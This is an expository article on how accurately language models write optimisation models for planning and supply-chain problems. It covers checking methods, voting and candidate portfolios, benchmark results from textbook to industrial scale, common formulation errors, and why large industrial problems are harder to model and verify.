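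The planted errors were probably easier to catch than natural ones. A program had reversed signs, swapped limits and multiplied numbers by ten, and a language model has no particular reason to make the same errors. Li and Hai therefore gave DeepSeek-V4-flash the 5,769 optimisation models that Qwen2.5-7B had written for four benchmarks. It flagged 96.5% of the models with a wrong optimal value, and 84.0% of the models it flagged had a wrong value. But it also flagged 35.6% of the models with the right value. Some of those contained real errors that didn't show in the value, though the sound tests flagged only 16.1% of the models with the right value. DeepSeek-V4-flash is much stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, so their errors are likely to be independent. Li and Hai didn't test how well DeepSeek-V4-flash reviews its own models.

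### Proofs first, opinions second

Li and Hai suggest that the modeller first deal with the models that fail a sound test, since each failure proves an error and identifies the number and the rule involved. They suggest that the modeller then go through the possible errors the judge reports, treating them as advice.

They tried this on the mutants, leaving out 24 that were harmless or beyond the reach of the sound tests. The two methods together caught 106 of the remaining 108. Both methods caught 62, the judge alone caught 43, and the sound tests alone caught one, so adding the tests barely raised the number of errors found. The tests were useful for sorting the reported errors, because they made 63 of them certain and every false report was on the second list.

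Sorting matters more when most of the optimisation models are correct. Suppose ten in a hundred are faulty, and the judge gives five verdicts on each one and performs as it did on this test. It would flag nine or ten of the faulty models and ten or eleven of the ninety correct ones, so about half of the models it flagged would be correct. A modeller who had already confirmed some of the errors by proof would have fewer doubtful cases to read.

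On a new problem the first list would be shorter, because without trusted constraints the sound tests miss every omitted constraint. Of the two checks, only the judge's opinion can then point to a missing constraint. The tests can also raise a false flag if a number's role is misread.

### Voting among several models

In a majority vote, a language model writes several optimisation models, a solver solves each, and the system returns the most common optimal value. Li and Hai had two language models write eight optimisation models for each problem. The table gives the share of problems with the right value from one attempt, from a majority vote, and from at least one of the eight. The last share is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the eight.

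| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: one | Vote | At least one | DeepSeek-V4-flash: one | Vote | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 35.1% | 39.3% | 50.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| MAMO, easy problems | 37.7% | 43.6% | 56.7% | 83.6% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | 11.7% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 24.2% |
| IndustryOR | 5.7% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% | 27.1% | 32.9% |

The vote raised Qwen's accuracy by up to six percentage points, but DeepSeek's by only about one. The results suggest that DeepSeek's attempts tended to fail on the same problems. If each of its eight attempts at an NL4Opt problem had an independent 82.4% chance of being right, at least five would be right for about 96% of the problems, and at least one would almost always be right. In fact, the vote was right for 83.2% of the problems, and all eight attempts were wrong for 12.3%.

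Errors in the answer key explain part of the gap. The design explains another part, because all eight attempts started from the same table of numbers and their roles, and a mistake in that table affected them all. But the gap is so wide that DeepSeek must often make the same mistake each time it tries a problem. For two-thirds of the IndustryOR problems, all eight attempts were wrong, so no method of choosing between them could have helped.

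When the language model writing the optimisation models was weak, a strong judge chose better than the vote. DeepSeek-V4-flash picked the right one of Qwen's models for 43.9% of the NL4Opt problems, compared with 39.3% for the vote. Combining the judge with the sound tests gave the same 43.9%. The judge can choose a correct answer that only a minority of the models give, while the vote can't.

A vote also selects only a number, and models that return the same number can differ. Suppose five of eight plant models return $780, but three of those five omit the contract. $780 wins the vote, and the system may then hand over a model without the contract. The methods for comparing two models can separate the five into those that allow a day with no housings and those that don't, and a plant manager can easily say which is right.

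### Keeping several candidates

A system can keep several optimisation models and let a person choose among them. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this approach, using one language model to both write and judge the candidates. The method guarantees that the portfolio contains good candidates if either the writing or the judging fits human preferences well.

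A portfolio of two models for the plant shows how either good writing or good judging can be enough. It holds the model that the language model writes most often and the one that it judges best. If most of the language model's attempts are correct, the portfolio includes the correct model even when the language model judges a faulty one best. If most attempts leave out the contract, but one is correct and the language model judges it best, the portfolio still includes the correct model. The guarantee doesn't apply when the same misreading spoils both the writing and the judging.

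Having several candidate models also lets a company look for a plan that is acceptable under all of them. In the earlier example in which a housing earns only $80, the models with and without the contract return different plans. One housing and seven brackets is feasible in both and earns at most $10 a day less than the best plan in either, so it is a sensible choice until the company knows which model is right. For "Housings are sold with two brackets each", the plan that suits both readings is two housings and four brackets, worth $600. If the manager meant "at least two brackets", this plan loses the plant $180 a day, and asking him would cost much less.

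### When every candidate contains the same misreading

Agreement shows that a language model reads a description consistently, but not that the reading is correct. The DeepSeek results show how often a consistent reading is wrong. If all eight models of the plant contain y = 2x, they will all return $600, and a reviewer that reads the sentence the same way will approve them. A portfolio will contain only that reading, so its one plan will look safe under every candidate.

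Asking a different question can sometimes avoid an error that a language model keeps making. GPT-4o-mini omitted flow balance when it wrote the optimisation model from the description, but included it when it wrote the standard problem. Review by another language model may also help, but only where it misreads the description differently from the first. Repeating the same request removes chance errors but not repeated ones.

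Neither review nor agreement between models helps when the description itself is wrong. If the manager misremembered the contract when he wrote "at least one a day", careful authors and reviewers will all agree on x ≥ 1.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement, because it gives the user a specific question to ask the manager. When the models agree, the user has no such question to ask, even if all the models are wrong.

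## How far accuracy falls from textbook supply chains to industrial problems

The more often the generated model is wrong, the more a user needs these checks. The best language models now correctly answer more than nine in ten single-paragraph textbook problems, but about four in ten problems from industry in a single attempt.

The plant is a typical simple problem. It has two variables and three constraints, and each NL4Opt problem has about four to eight variables and constraints combined. All the numbers are in the text, so the language model only has to put each one in the right place. An industrial problem has thousands of variables and constraints, sometimes more than a million, and its numbers are in files. The language model has to write rules that cover all the variables and constraints, such as "for every machine and every day", and code that reads the right columns.

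Most test problems are much closer in size to textbook examples than to industrial problems. In *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared ten common benchmarks and found that the problems often have only 4 to 120 variables and constraints. Even IndustryOR, whose problems come from manufacturing, logistics, finance and energy, has few with more than 100 variables and constraints.

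### Scores from September 2026

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, gave language models one attempt at each problem in seven benchmarks, five of which appear below. They counted an answer as right if its optimal value was within one part in a million of the recorded value. MIPLIB-NL is the industrial benchmark, and its data is in files.

| Language model | NL4Opt (245 problems) | MAMO, easy (642) | MAMO-ComplexLP (203) | IndustryOR (100) | MIPLIB-NL (220) |
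|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 67.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.2% | 94.2% | 93.1% | 64.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.5% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 63.0% | 28.2% |
| SIRL (32 billion parameters) | 98.0% | 94.6% | 61.1% | 42.0% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.5 missed 11 of the 245 short problems in NL4Opt and 156 of the 220 industrial problems in MIPLIB-NL. SIRL, which was trained specifically to write optimisation models, has the highest NL4Opt score in the table but solved almost none of the industrial problems. A high score on short problems is therefore poor evidence that a system can handle a company's data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

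Some of the failures on MIPLIB-NL may not be modelling errors. Gurobi, for example, stops by default once it has proved that its plan is within 0.01% of the best possible. It nearly always finds the exact optimum on a small problem, but on a large one a faithful model can return a value that is slightly off and fail a test that allows an error of only one part in a million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test also gives no credit for a quick method that finds a nearly optimal plan.

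They also trained their own language models, rewarding programs that returned the right value and adding a bonus for correct programs that used a less common method. This raised the MIPLIB-NL score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 10.5% to 30.0%. With eight attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 45.0% of problems.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of file handling. The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on word problems with the numbers in the text, and another on the same problems with the numbers in files. The first scored 16.8% on MIPLIB-NL and the second scored 21.8%. Practice at reading data from files helped, but it closed only a small part of the gap.

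### The easy end

Small open models can now do well on the easy benchmarks if they can run their own code. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. Its score on NL4Opt rose from 71.8% when it wrote one program and stopped to 92.7% when it could also run the program, read the solver's output and revise its formulas and code. It had no access to the recorded answers. Running and revising also raised its score on IndustryOR from 27.5% to 47.2% and on MAMO's complex problems from 22.2% to 38.4%, but it still failed more than half of the problems in each set.

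NL4Opt's organisers meant it to be harder than it is for general language models. According to *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026), the training problems cover only sales, advertising and investment, while the test set adds production, transport and the sciences. A system trained on the competition's data therefore had to cope with unfamiliar fields. General language models were trained on text about all of these fields, so the change of subject hardly hinders them.

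*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a June 2026 survey, gives the best reported scores as 97.3% on NL4Opt, 96% on MAMO's easy problems and 57% on IndustryOR. It treats such scores as optimistic because 15% to 54% of the recorded answers are wrong, depending on the benchmark. On the easy problems, errors in the answer key may now cost as many points as the language models' own errors.

OptiGuide, an early system for supply chains that Microsoft researchers described in 2023, answered planners' questions about an optimisation model that experts had already written. Suppose the plant manager asks what happens if the inspection benches close two hours early. The language model changes eight hours to six in the data and runs the solver again, and the answer is four housings and two brackets, worth $660. The new plan still meets the contract because the experts' model already includes it. OptiGuide's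 success at such questions is evidence that language models can edit and explain a trusted model, but not that they can write one.

### How MIPLIB-NL was built

MIPLIB is a public library of MILPs that solver developers use to test their programs. Many of its models came from practitioners with real planning problems. A MIPLIB file contains variables, coefficients and limits, but no description of the problem. Li and colleagues worked backwards from 223 of these models to produce written descriptions.

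1. Experts recovered the rules behind the coefficients. They studied the names of the variables, repeated patterns in the constraints and, where they could find them, the papers that the models came from. They then grouped constraints of the same form into families.
2. They wrote a clause for each family and put the numbers in separate files. A language model could polish the wording, but it was not allowed to add a constraint, invent a number or change a reference to the data.
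3. They tested whether the description and the files were enough to rebuild the model. Several language models had up to eight attempts each, and one attempt with the same result as the original was enough. If every attempt failed, experts reviewed the description and corrected any faults they found.

In a description of this kind, the plant's inspection and machining limits would become one rule: for each kind of work, all products together may not use more hours than are available. For a factory with fifty kinds of work over 365 days, the same sentence would produce 18,250 constraints, so the descriptions stay short while the models grow to more than a million variables and constraints.

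The answers are more reliable than those of most benchmarks, because solver developers have used the original models for years. The descriptions are less certain. When no language model could rebuild a model, the only check on its description was an expert review of the structure, not of every line. Some of the problems that no language model solves may therefore have mistakes in their descriptions, which would lower the measured accuracy. The choice of problems biases accuracy upward, because the researchers kept only models that they could translate reliably, which left out the most obscure industrial ones.

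### The February 2026 scores

Li and colleagues tested fourteen systems, all now at least one generation old. The last three rows are averages.

| System | NL4Opt | MIPLIB-NL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 78% | 30% |
| Nine general language models | 77% | 27% |
| Five models trained for optimisation | 82% | 2% |
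| All fourteen | 79% | 18% |

The overall average of 18% makes general language models look worse than they were, because the five specially trained models pull it down.

GPT-5.1 scored 39% in this test, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 29% in September. The lower score probably doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse at this task, because the two groups used different prompts and scored different sets of problems. Li and colleagues left out 23 of the 223 problems, eight that are infeasible and fifteen that have no proven optimum, while Zhang and colleagues left out only three, which had empty data files.

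Other comparisons between studies are just as unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% on MAMO's complex problems in the September test, but 46% in *OPTSKILLS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used a slightly larger version of the set. Corrected answers probably explain much of the difference. Prompts also affect scores. One 4-billion-parameter model solved 91.8% of the NL4Opt problems when Zhang and colleagues told it to formulate a model for Gurobi, and 72.7% when they let it choose its own method. The fall from NL4Opt to MIPLIB-NL is much larger than this prompt effect, exceeding 40 percentage points for every system in both studies.

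### Size and types of failure

Accuracy on MIPLIB-NL depends less on size than one might expect. The counts below include the 23 problems that the researchers did not score.

| Variables and constraints | Problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | 46 | 32.3% |
| 500 to 999 | 21 | 22.2% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 72 | 24.9% |
| 10,000 or more | 84 | 20.4% |

Accuracy is only twelve points lower on the largest problems than on the smallest. The second group has just 21 problems, so its low score may be chance. The bigger drop is already present in small problems. Those with fewer than 500 variables and constraints, some no larger than problems in older benchmarks, were solved only a third of the time. Large problems can sometimes be solved too, as the agent system in *OPTSKILLS* solved one with 87,482 variables.

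Li and colleagues attributed 48.3% of the nine general language models' failures to modelling errors, 45.0% to code that failed to run, and 6.7% to timeouts. The modelling errors included missing capacity and balance constraints, loops that covered only part of a list, and variables tied to the wrong data.

Out of every 100 attempts by a general language model, roughly 27 were right, 33 failed to run, 5 ran out of time and 35 contained a wrong model. A user would notice a crash or a timeout, but more than half of the 62 attempts that ran to the end were wrong. Some of those 35 wrong models must have ended with the message "infeasible", so the share that failed without any warning was somewhat lower.

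An agent that repairs its own code should remove many of the crashes. The agent in *OPTSKILLS* could run and revise its programs, and had a library of notes on how to model common types of problem. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 26.9% of MIPLIB-NL, compared with the 22.4% that Li and colleagues had measured for the same language model reasoning without such help. The true gain may be a little larger, because 26.9% matches 60 of all 223 problems, which suggests that Yang and colleagues included those without a proven optimum in the total. The gain is still small for a system that can fix crashes, which suggests that many programs that crash also contain a wrong optimisation model.

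### Descriptions with nothing left out

Li and colleagues designed MIPLIB-NL's descriptions so that "no modeling decisions are left implicit". The scores therefore measure only how well a language model translates a complete specification, whereas a real brief usually leaves some constraints implicit.

The test is also harsher than real use in one respect, because the language model can't ask questions or get feedback on its first plan. A company can provide answers and feedback, so its final optimisation model may be better than the scores suggest, even if the first draft is worse.

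### A retailer's supply chain

RetailOpt-190, which Lian and colleagues published together with ReLoop in February 2026, is the closest of these tests to an everyday supply-chain problem. A retailer decides how much of each product to order and when, to minimise the cost of purchases, storage, waste and lost sales. The basic version covers twenty weeks, five distribution centres and three products, which keep for ten, eight and four weeks.

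The description and its data fit in a single prompt, but the model needs 5,400 variables. Of these, 2,200 track the stock of each product, in each centre and each week, by the number of weeks left before it expires. Another 2,200 record the sales from that stock, and the rest cover orders, waste, lost sales and substitution.

The benchmark changes this basic version in eight families of scenarios.

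| Family | Problems | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Core operations | 20 | Waste costs twenty times as much |
| Product range and substitution | 30 | No product can replace another |
| Limited resources | 20 | Storage falls to 30% of its usual level |
| Changing demand and supply | 30 | No supply for the first five weeks |
| Extreme conditions | 20 | Demand is five times as high |
| Order rules | 20 | Orders must be in packs of 100 |
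| Networks of sites | 30 | Centres can send stock to one another |
| Returns, labour and waste limits | 20 | Customers return up to 20% of what they buy |

The 190 problems consist of 38 scenarios in five versions each. Four of the versions vary demand and storage by up to 15%. A language model that misunderstands a scenario will probably fail all five versions, so the results are weaker evidence than results on 190 unrelated problems would be.

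The table gives the number of problems out of 190. "Right" means the optimal value was within 0.01% of the recorded one, or within 1% for the family with order rules.

| System | Returned a feasible plan | Right | Wrong, with a feasible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, direct request | 137 | 43 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with ReLoop | 190 | 59 | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct request | 173 | 1 | 172 |
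| DeepSeek-V3.2, with ReLoop | 185 | 11 | 174 |

Claude got 22.6% of the problems right with a direct request. The earlier figures of 91.1% feasible and 0.5% right were DeepSeek's. Three models with 32 billion parameters, two of them trained for optimisation, got none right.

With ReLoop, every one of Claude's programs returned a plan, including those for the 53 problems that had previously failed visibly. The net result was 16 more right answers and 37 more wrong plans, and the chance that a returned plan was right stayed at 31%. Repairing crashes and infeasible models is worth doing, but here it mostly replaced visible failures with wrong plans that raised no error.

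Few of Claude's wrong answers were near misses. Its score with ReLoop rose only from 31.1% to 35.3% when Lian and colleagues accepted any value within 1% of the right one. These results are also dated, though the June survey still listed 31.1% as the best score on this benchmark.

Several errors recurred, and each can leave a model that runs normally:

- **Reversed shelf life.** In the reference model, yoghurt that keeps for four weeks arrives with the label 4, and the label falls by one each week. Whatever is unsold at label 1 becomes waste. Language models often reverse the order. If new stock arrives with label 1, the model throws it away after one week.
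- **Reversed substitution.** The description lets the premium product fill orders for the basic one. Language models often let the basic product fill premium orders instead. A basic unit costs $10, a premium unit costs $20, and a lost premium sale costs $80, so this error makes the plan look much cheaper than it is. In pilot tests with four leading language models, the error rate was about 35%.
- **Free opening stock.** The retailer starts with no old stock. If the model doesn't state this, the solver can assume any amount of it at no cost, and the total cost falls to almost nothing.
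- **Charging twice for expiring stock.** Units in their last week either sell or become waste, so they should not also incur the cost of storage into the next week. Language models often charge for both.

A user would probably notice a total cost near zero, but the double charge is much harder to see. For the basic product, it adds $1 of storage to a $2 waste cost, so the solver orders slightly too little and the plan still looks sensible.

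### Small problems that are still hard

Problems need not be large to be hard for language models. *OptiVerse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,000 problems, many from areas that earlier benchmarks neglect, such as decisions under uncertainty, competition between decision-makers and the control of systems that change over time. On the hardest problems, even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025, struggled to get more than 27% right. Errors in the modelling logic were the main cause of failure.

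Untidy data can also lower accuracy on textbook problems. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) moved the numbers in problems from MAMO and NLP4LP out of the text and into tables. In some versions the tables contain irrelevant columns. In others the language model must calculate a figure, such as net profit from revenue and expenses, or forecast one from at least seven past values. They designed the changes to keep the same optimal value, so the underlying planning problem is no harder. Scores generally fell as soon as the numbers moved into tables, before any of the other complications.

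The best score was 0.77, but a program earns partial credit according to how close its optimal value is to the recorded one. The plant model without its inspection limit, which returns $840 instead of $780, would score 0.92, so the share of faithful models could be well below 77%. The systems had only one attempt and had to write in AMPL, a specialised modelling language, so unfamiliar syntax may explain some of the lost points. The strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest.

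## Why industrial problems are harder to model and to check

Size explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Language models did about twelve points worse on the largest MIPLIB-NL problems than on the smallest, and they failed most of the small ones too. Researchers have suggested several other causes, and some have tested them by changing only one feature of a problem.

### Rules that textbooks don't contain

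A few standard problems, such as packing a knapsack or finding the shortest tour, appear in so many textbooks that a language model can write their formulations almost from memory. It may go wrong when a problem departs from the standard form. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *OPT-Engine* with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, two language models from late 2025.

They first made the wording harder. In one problem, the task of finding a delivery driver's shortest route through some cities became finding the shortest "Hamiltonian tour" of the same cities, with the same distances. Accuracy stayed about the same. They then added a fixed amount to the objective, such as a ten-kilometre detour that the driver must make on any route, and this barely reduced accuracy either.

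Adding one or two simple constraints lowered accuracy far more. In the tour problem, two of the cities had no direct road between them, and the tour had to include exactly one of two named roads. In the knapsack problem, the hiker had to take exactly one of two items, and taking a third item cut the capacity by two kilograms. Each rule fits on one line and needs no new variables. Some of the failed formulations left the new rules out. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models rely on familiar formulations instead of working through the constraints. If so, a language model is more likely to leave out the plant's contract than its capacity limits.

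The real damage may be greater than the scores show, because Chen and colleagues used value matching. In their four-city example, the shortest tour is 387.5 kilometres long and already obeys both added road rules, so a program that ignored those rules would still get the right length and be marked correct.

Another possible explanation is that every extra rule, familiar or not, gives the language model one more chance to make a mistake. The inventory version of the test supports this. Its added rules were both of common kinds, a cap on one day's order and a minimum stock on another day, and accuracy fell there too. Adding standard rules to one copy of a problem and the same number of unusual rules to another would separate the two explanations.

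Unfamiliar syntax seems to explain only part of the difficulty. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 and sorts its errors on optimisation problems. Five worked examples in the prompt removed many of the formatting and coding mistakes, but the remaining errors mostly involved whole numbers, complex constraints, ratios and nonlinear formulas. In one problem, the language model had to find the closest rescue point on a parabolic boundary. It wrote the distance as a fourth-order formula, which Gurobi rejects. With the examples, it avoided the error message but still returned the wrong distance. The usual remedy is to add a variable for the point's height and a constraint that ties it to the curve, which leaves a quadratic objective that Gurobi accepts.

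### Long lists of numbers and repeated rules

An industrial description may state a rule once for hundreds of products, sites and days. The language model has to choose the right formula and connect it to the right numbers. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, studied these two tasks separately. "Bind" here means attaching numbers to formulas and is unrelated to binding constraints. They increased the amount of data in the prompt while keeping the formulation the same. The table shows accuracy on 50 problems with little data and 50 with a lot.

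| Type of problem | Data in the prompt (tokens) | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping goods at the lowest cost | 1,400 → 23,000 | 100% → 90% | 100% → 32% |
| Shipping with cost and emissions targets | 3,600 → 35,000 | 70% → 48% | 60% → 0% |
| Staffing a queue | 5,400 → 34,000 | 80% → 66% | 56% → 0% |

Both language models solved every small problem of the first type, so they could formulate it correctly. They failed on some of the larger ones because they had to copy more numbers. If a language model copies each number correctly 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it copies all 14 numbers of a small problem correctly 98.6% of the time. A problem with 20 warehouses and 50 shops has 1,000 shipping costs, and the model copies them all correctly only 37% of the time.

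*OR-LLM-Bench*, by Gao, Ge and colleagues, describes an "effective context limit", a length beyond which variables and constraints become inconsistent. For GPT-5 nano on one task, this limit was about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages of text, which is far less than the model can accept. Splitting the problem into parts and modelling each one separately didn't solve this.

The strongest objection is that the numbers don't have to be in the prompt. When Gao and colleagues moved them to a file that the program could read, accuracy on the affected problems rose by 12 to 27 percentage points for every language model they tested. With up to three rounds of correction, GPT-5 reached 95.8% and GPT-5-Nano 82.4%. But their files were clean and clearly labelled, and the corrections relied on benchmark information that a company wouldn't have, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a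 company should expect.

A file also doesn't help if the formula for a repeated rule is wrong. Suppose the plant plans five days at once, and the language model writes one inspection limit and one machining limit for the whole week instead of one for each day. The optimal value is $3,900, five times the daily $780, so the model passes value matching. But the solver could schedule all thirty of the week's brackets on Monday, when only eight hours of bench time are available.

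### Data that need work first

Companies keep their data for other purposes, so an optimisation model may need only a few rows of a table, or a figure that no table contains. Liang, Lu and colleagues collected 101 problems with data in separate files for *Large-Scale Optimization Model Auto-Formulation* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both fell below 50% accuracy once the input exceeded 800 tokens.

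In one of the simpler problems in their reference collection, a shop wants to earn as much as possible from one brand of shoes. The language model has to find the brand's four styles in a sales file and read the revenue, stock and demand for each. The optimisation is easy because the shop has more stock than demand for every style, so it should serve every customer. But if the language model picks the wrong rows, the solver will still return an optimal plan, calculated from the wrong shoes' data.

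Liang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that this cause can be removed. Their system classifies the problem, draws up a step-by-step procedure from similar solved examples, and then follows it using tools that fetch the relevant data. It scored above 76% both with a small open model and with GPT-4.1, which is much older than the two models that fell below 50%, so a better procedure made up for a weaker language model. However, the system depends on a library of 96 solved problems, and a company's problem may not resemble any of them. In tests on simulated data for seat allocation and flight planning at Singapore Airlines, it mostly did better than competing methods.

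Finding the right column is harder when several look plausible. In the NLData2Opt experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant columns did little to lower scores until the added columns were close in meaning to the right ones. A common result was a formula that used a name the program had never defined.

Sometimes the language model has to calculate a figure before it can use it. Suppose the plant's table lists a twelve-hour shift and two hours of daily maintenance instead of the ten machining hours. A language model that overlooks the maintenance allows twelve hours, and the solver returns four housings and four brackets, worth $840. Liu and colleagues describe another mistake, in which the language model writes a false constraint for each figure instead of combining them. In this example, it could write one limit of twelve hours and another of two, which would leave a single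 housing as the only feasible plan.

Some language models calculated the figure correctly but then added irrelevant constraints that ruled out good plans. Others forecast next month's demand accurately but didn't use the forecast in the formulation. Simple forecasting methods did well enough that poor forecasts couldn't explain the fall in scores. Liu and colleagues had language models adapt their tables from textbook problems, so they don't claim that the tables represent industrial data.

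### Physical processes and diagrams

In a refinery, a brewery or a steelworks, many constraints come from physics, and the description may not state them. For example, if three tonnes an hour of water at 80 degrees mix with one tonne an hour at 20 degrees, the mixture is at 65 degrees. If the optimisation model omits this rule, the solver can set the mixture to any temperature at no cost. The rule is also harder to write than the plant's other constraints. If both the flows and the temperatures are decisions, it multiplies variables together, which makes the model nonlinear.

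The layout matters too, and engineers usually show it in a diagram. For *little m*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such problems, most with a diagram, from textbooks on process control and chemical engineering. Their system, also called little m, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with a library of engineering knowledge. They scored the formulations written by little m, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model from 0 to 1 by how closely each matched an expert's.

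| Part of the formulation | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | little m | little m without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 0.673 | 0.699 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Objective | 0.526 | 0.553 | 0.518 | 0.468 |
| Constraints | 0.389 | 0.395 | 0.418 | 0.383 |

All three systems scored lowest on constraints. Taking away the diagrams lowered the scores for the objective and the constraints, but only slightly.

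These scores are a crude measure of correctness. The scoring program compares the symbols in two formulas, so a correct constraint written in another way loses points, and a score of 0.418 doesn't mean that 42% of the constraints were right. Ye and colleagues never ran the formulations in a solver. They did have eight doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers compare the three systems on 20 of the problems, and little m got 52% of the votes on constraints. Some of that lead may come from little m's use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the other two systems used different language models. The study is good evidence that constraints are the hardest part of these problems, but weaker evidence that diagrams are the reason.

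### Rules that nobody wrote down

Ye and colleagues give the example of an engineer who takes for granted that a tank cannot overflow. A language model can infer this rule from general knowledge, although it may still leave out the constraint. Other unwritten rules are known only to a few people. For example, the lorry that collects a plant's housings may not come on Fridays, or an old machine may need an hour to warm up after a cold night. A language model can't infer these rules from general knowledge, however capable it is.

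Language models often do well with general knowledge. For example, GPT-5 solved 80% of the small staffing problems in the table above, which require a formula from queueing theory as well as the data. The main obstacle is the local rules, which benchmarks rarely test because a problem needs a complete description to have a single right answer.

Ye and colleagues came closest to a test. They removed facts about the layout, the operating limits or the controls from the descriptions, and little m's constraint score fell from 0.418 to 0.314. They then let little m question a simulated user, who revealed a missing fact only when a question was relevant to it, and the score recovered to 0.423. The objective score fell from 0.518 to 0.431 and rose only to 0.443 after the questions.

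This result suggests that a language model can recover many facts missing from a description by asking questions. But the test was easier than finding rules that nobody has put into words, because the simulated user had all the missing facts in writing and recognised every relevant question. A plant manager may not think of the lorry when someone asks about capacity.

### Why checking gets harder too

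Most of the checks in earlier sections solve the optimisation model many times. ReLoop, for example, can run twenty probes on one model. For the plant model, they would take less than a second. If an industrial model takes four hours to solve, twenty probes run one after another take more than three days, and they must be run again after every repair.

Users can set a time limit, but this makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the solver stops after an hour with a plan that earns $780,000 and a proof that no plan can earn more than $800,000. The tester then adds machine hours and solves again, and the solver finds a plan that earns $775,000, with a proven upper limit of $805,000. The maximum profit should not fall when capacity rises, because the first plan is still feasible, but the second search may have stopped before finding a plan as good. The results would prove an error only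 if the second upper limit were below $780,000. The test can therefore miss errors whose effect on profit is small compared with the gap between the best plan found and the upper limit.

A test can also miss an error that affects only one member of a large family of constraints. Most constraints in a large model are slack, which is why the guaranteed chance of catching a mutant fell to 1% in an earlier example. Suppose the plant plans a year, with one contract constraint for each day. The programmer writes `range(1, 365)`, which stops at 364 in Python, so the last day has no contract constraint. The plan includes two housings that day anyway. If a probe raises the contract to a hundred housings on every day, the other 364 days make the model infeasible, and the probe passes. Changing one day at a time would find the error, but only when the tester reaches the last day.

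A person can't check an industrial model by reading every constraint. The plant model is five lines long, but the 18,250 capacity constraints in the previous section's factory example would take about five hours to read at one a second. Reviewers instead read the general formulas, which may fit on a page or two. The formulas show whether a rule exists and covers the right things, but not whether a table had a blank entry for one machine in March. The plan itself may also contain thousands of numbers, so a person is less likely to notice one that makes no sense.

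### Correct models that are too slow

An industrial model can also be correct and still be of little use because it takes too long to solve. Two models can allow the same whole-number plans and take very different times. Suppose a machine can make up to six units, but only two if a certain option is switched on. The modeller writes z = 1 when the option is on and 0 when it is off, and then has a choice of constraints:

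```
x ≤ 2 + 8(1 − z)      (loose)
x ≤ 2 + 4(1 − z)      (tight)
```

Combined with x ≤ 6, both versions give the right limit when z is 0 or 1. But a solver starts by letting z take fractional values, and at z = ½ the loose version allows six units while the tight one allows four. The loose version makes partly switched-on options look better than they are, so the solver has to split the problem into more cases to rule them out.

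Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, measured how such choices affect solving time on 561 problems. Each problem had an ordinary formulation and an expert one that used a particular technique to save time. They asked eleven language models to solve the problems. Programs with the right optimal value took between 1.5 and 2 times as much solver time in total as the expert formulations. In one case, GPT-5.5's formulation took 236 times as long to solve as the expert's. In another, it used 5,472 yes-or-no variables while the expert's used 288, and it took 178 times as long.

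The language models' programs compare better with ordinary formulations, needing only about half to two-thirds as much solver time. The researchers had also designed the problems to suit the expert techniques. But although the typical program finished in about half a minute, the slowest tenth took up about 70% of the total solver time. A company with one important model to run every night therefore can't rely on the typical case.

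Counting variables and constraints doesn't reveal which programs will be slow. Among 735 correct programs that were smaller than the expert's version, 61% still took longer to solve. Asking a language model for faster code can lead it to take unreliable shortcuts. The rewritten program then has to be checked again, though here the slow version can serve as the trusted reference.

The solver reported an optimal plan for 4,602 of the 6,171 programs, but 338 of those plans had the wrong value.

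### What better language models will change

Some of these difficulties should shrink as language models improve, and they are improving quickly. Baek tested four language models released within eight months of one another, and the newest was far better than the oldest at writing algorithms. GPT-5.6 Sol's success, described earlier, held up even when it had to write one algorithm for a whole class of problems in response to a single request. Baek ran the algorithms for assortment problems, in which a shop chooses what to stock, on 3,393 cases.

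The problems in Baek's study were already stated in exact mathematical terms, with every number given. Baek deliberately left out formulation and data preparation to study algorithm design alone. The results also got worse when the request was less specific. A single algorithm for all the queueing networks did much worse than a separate one for each type of network.

Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, chose ten MILPs from MIPLIB that were still open after nine years of work on solvers and algorithms, along with open problems from three libraries of other problem types. Some of the problems had millions of variables. One GPT-6.2 Astra agent worked on each problem for about half an hour on average and did better than all existing software at finding good solutions and proving how good they were.

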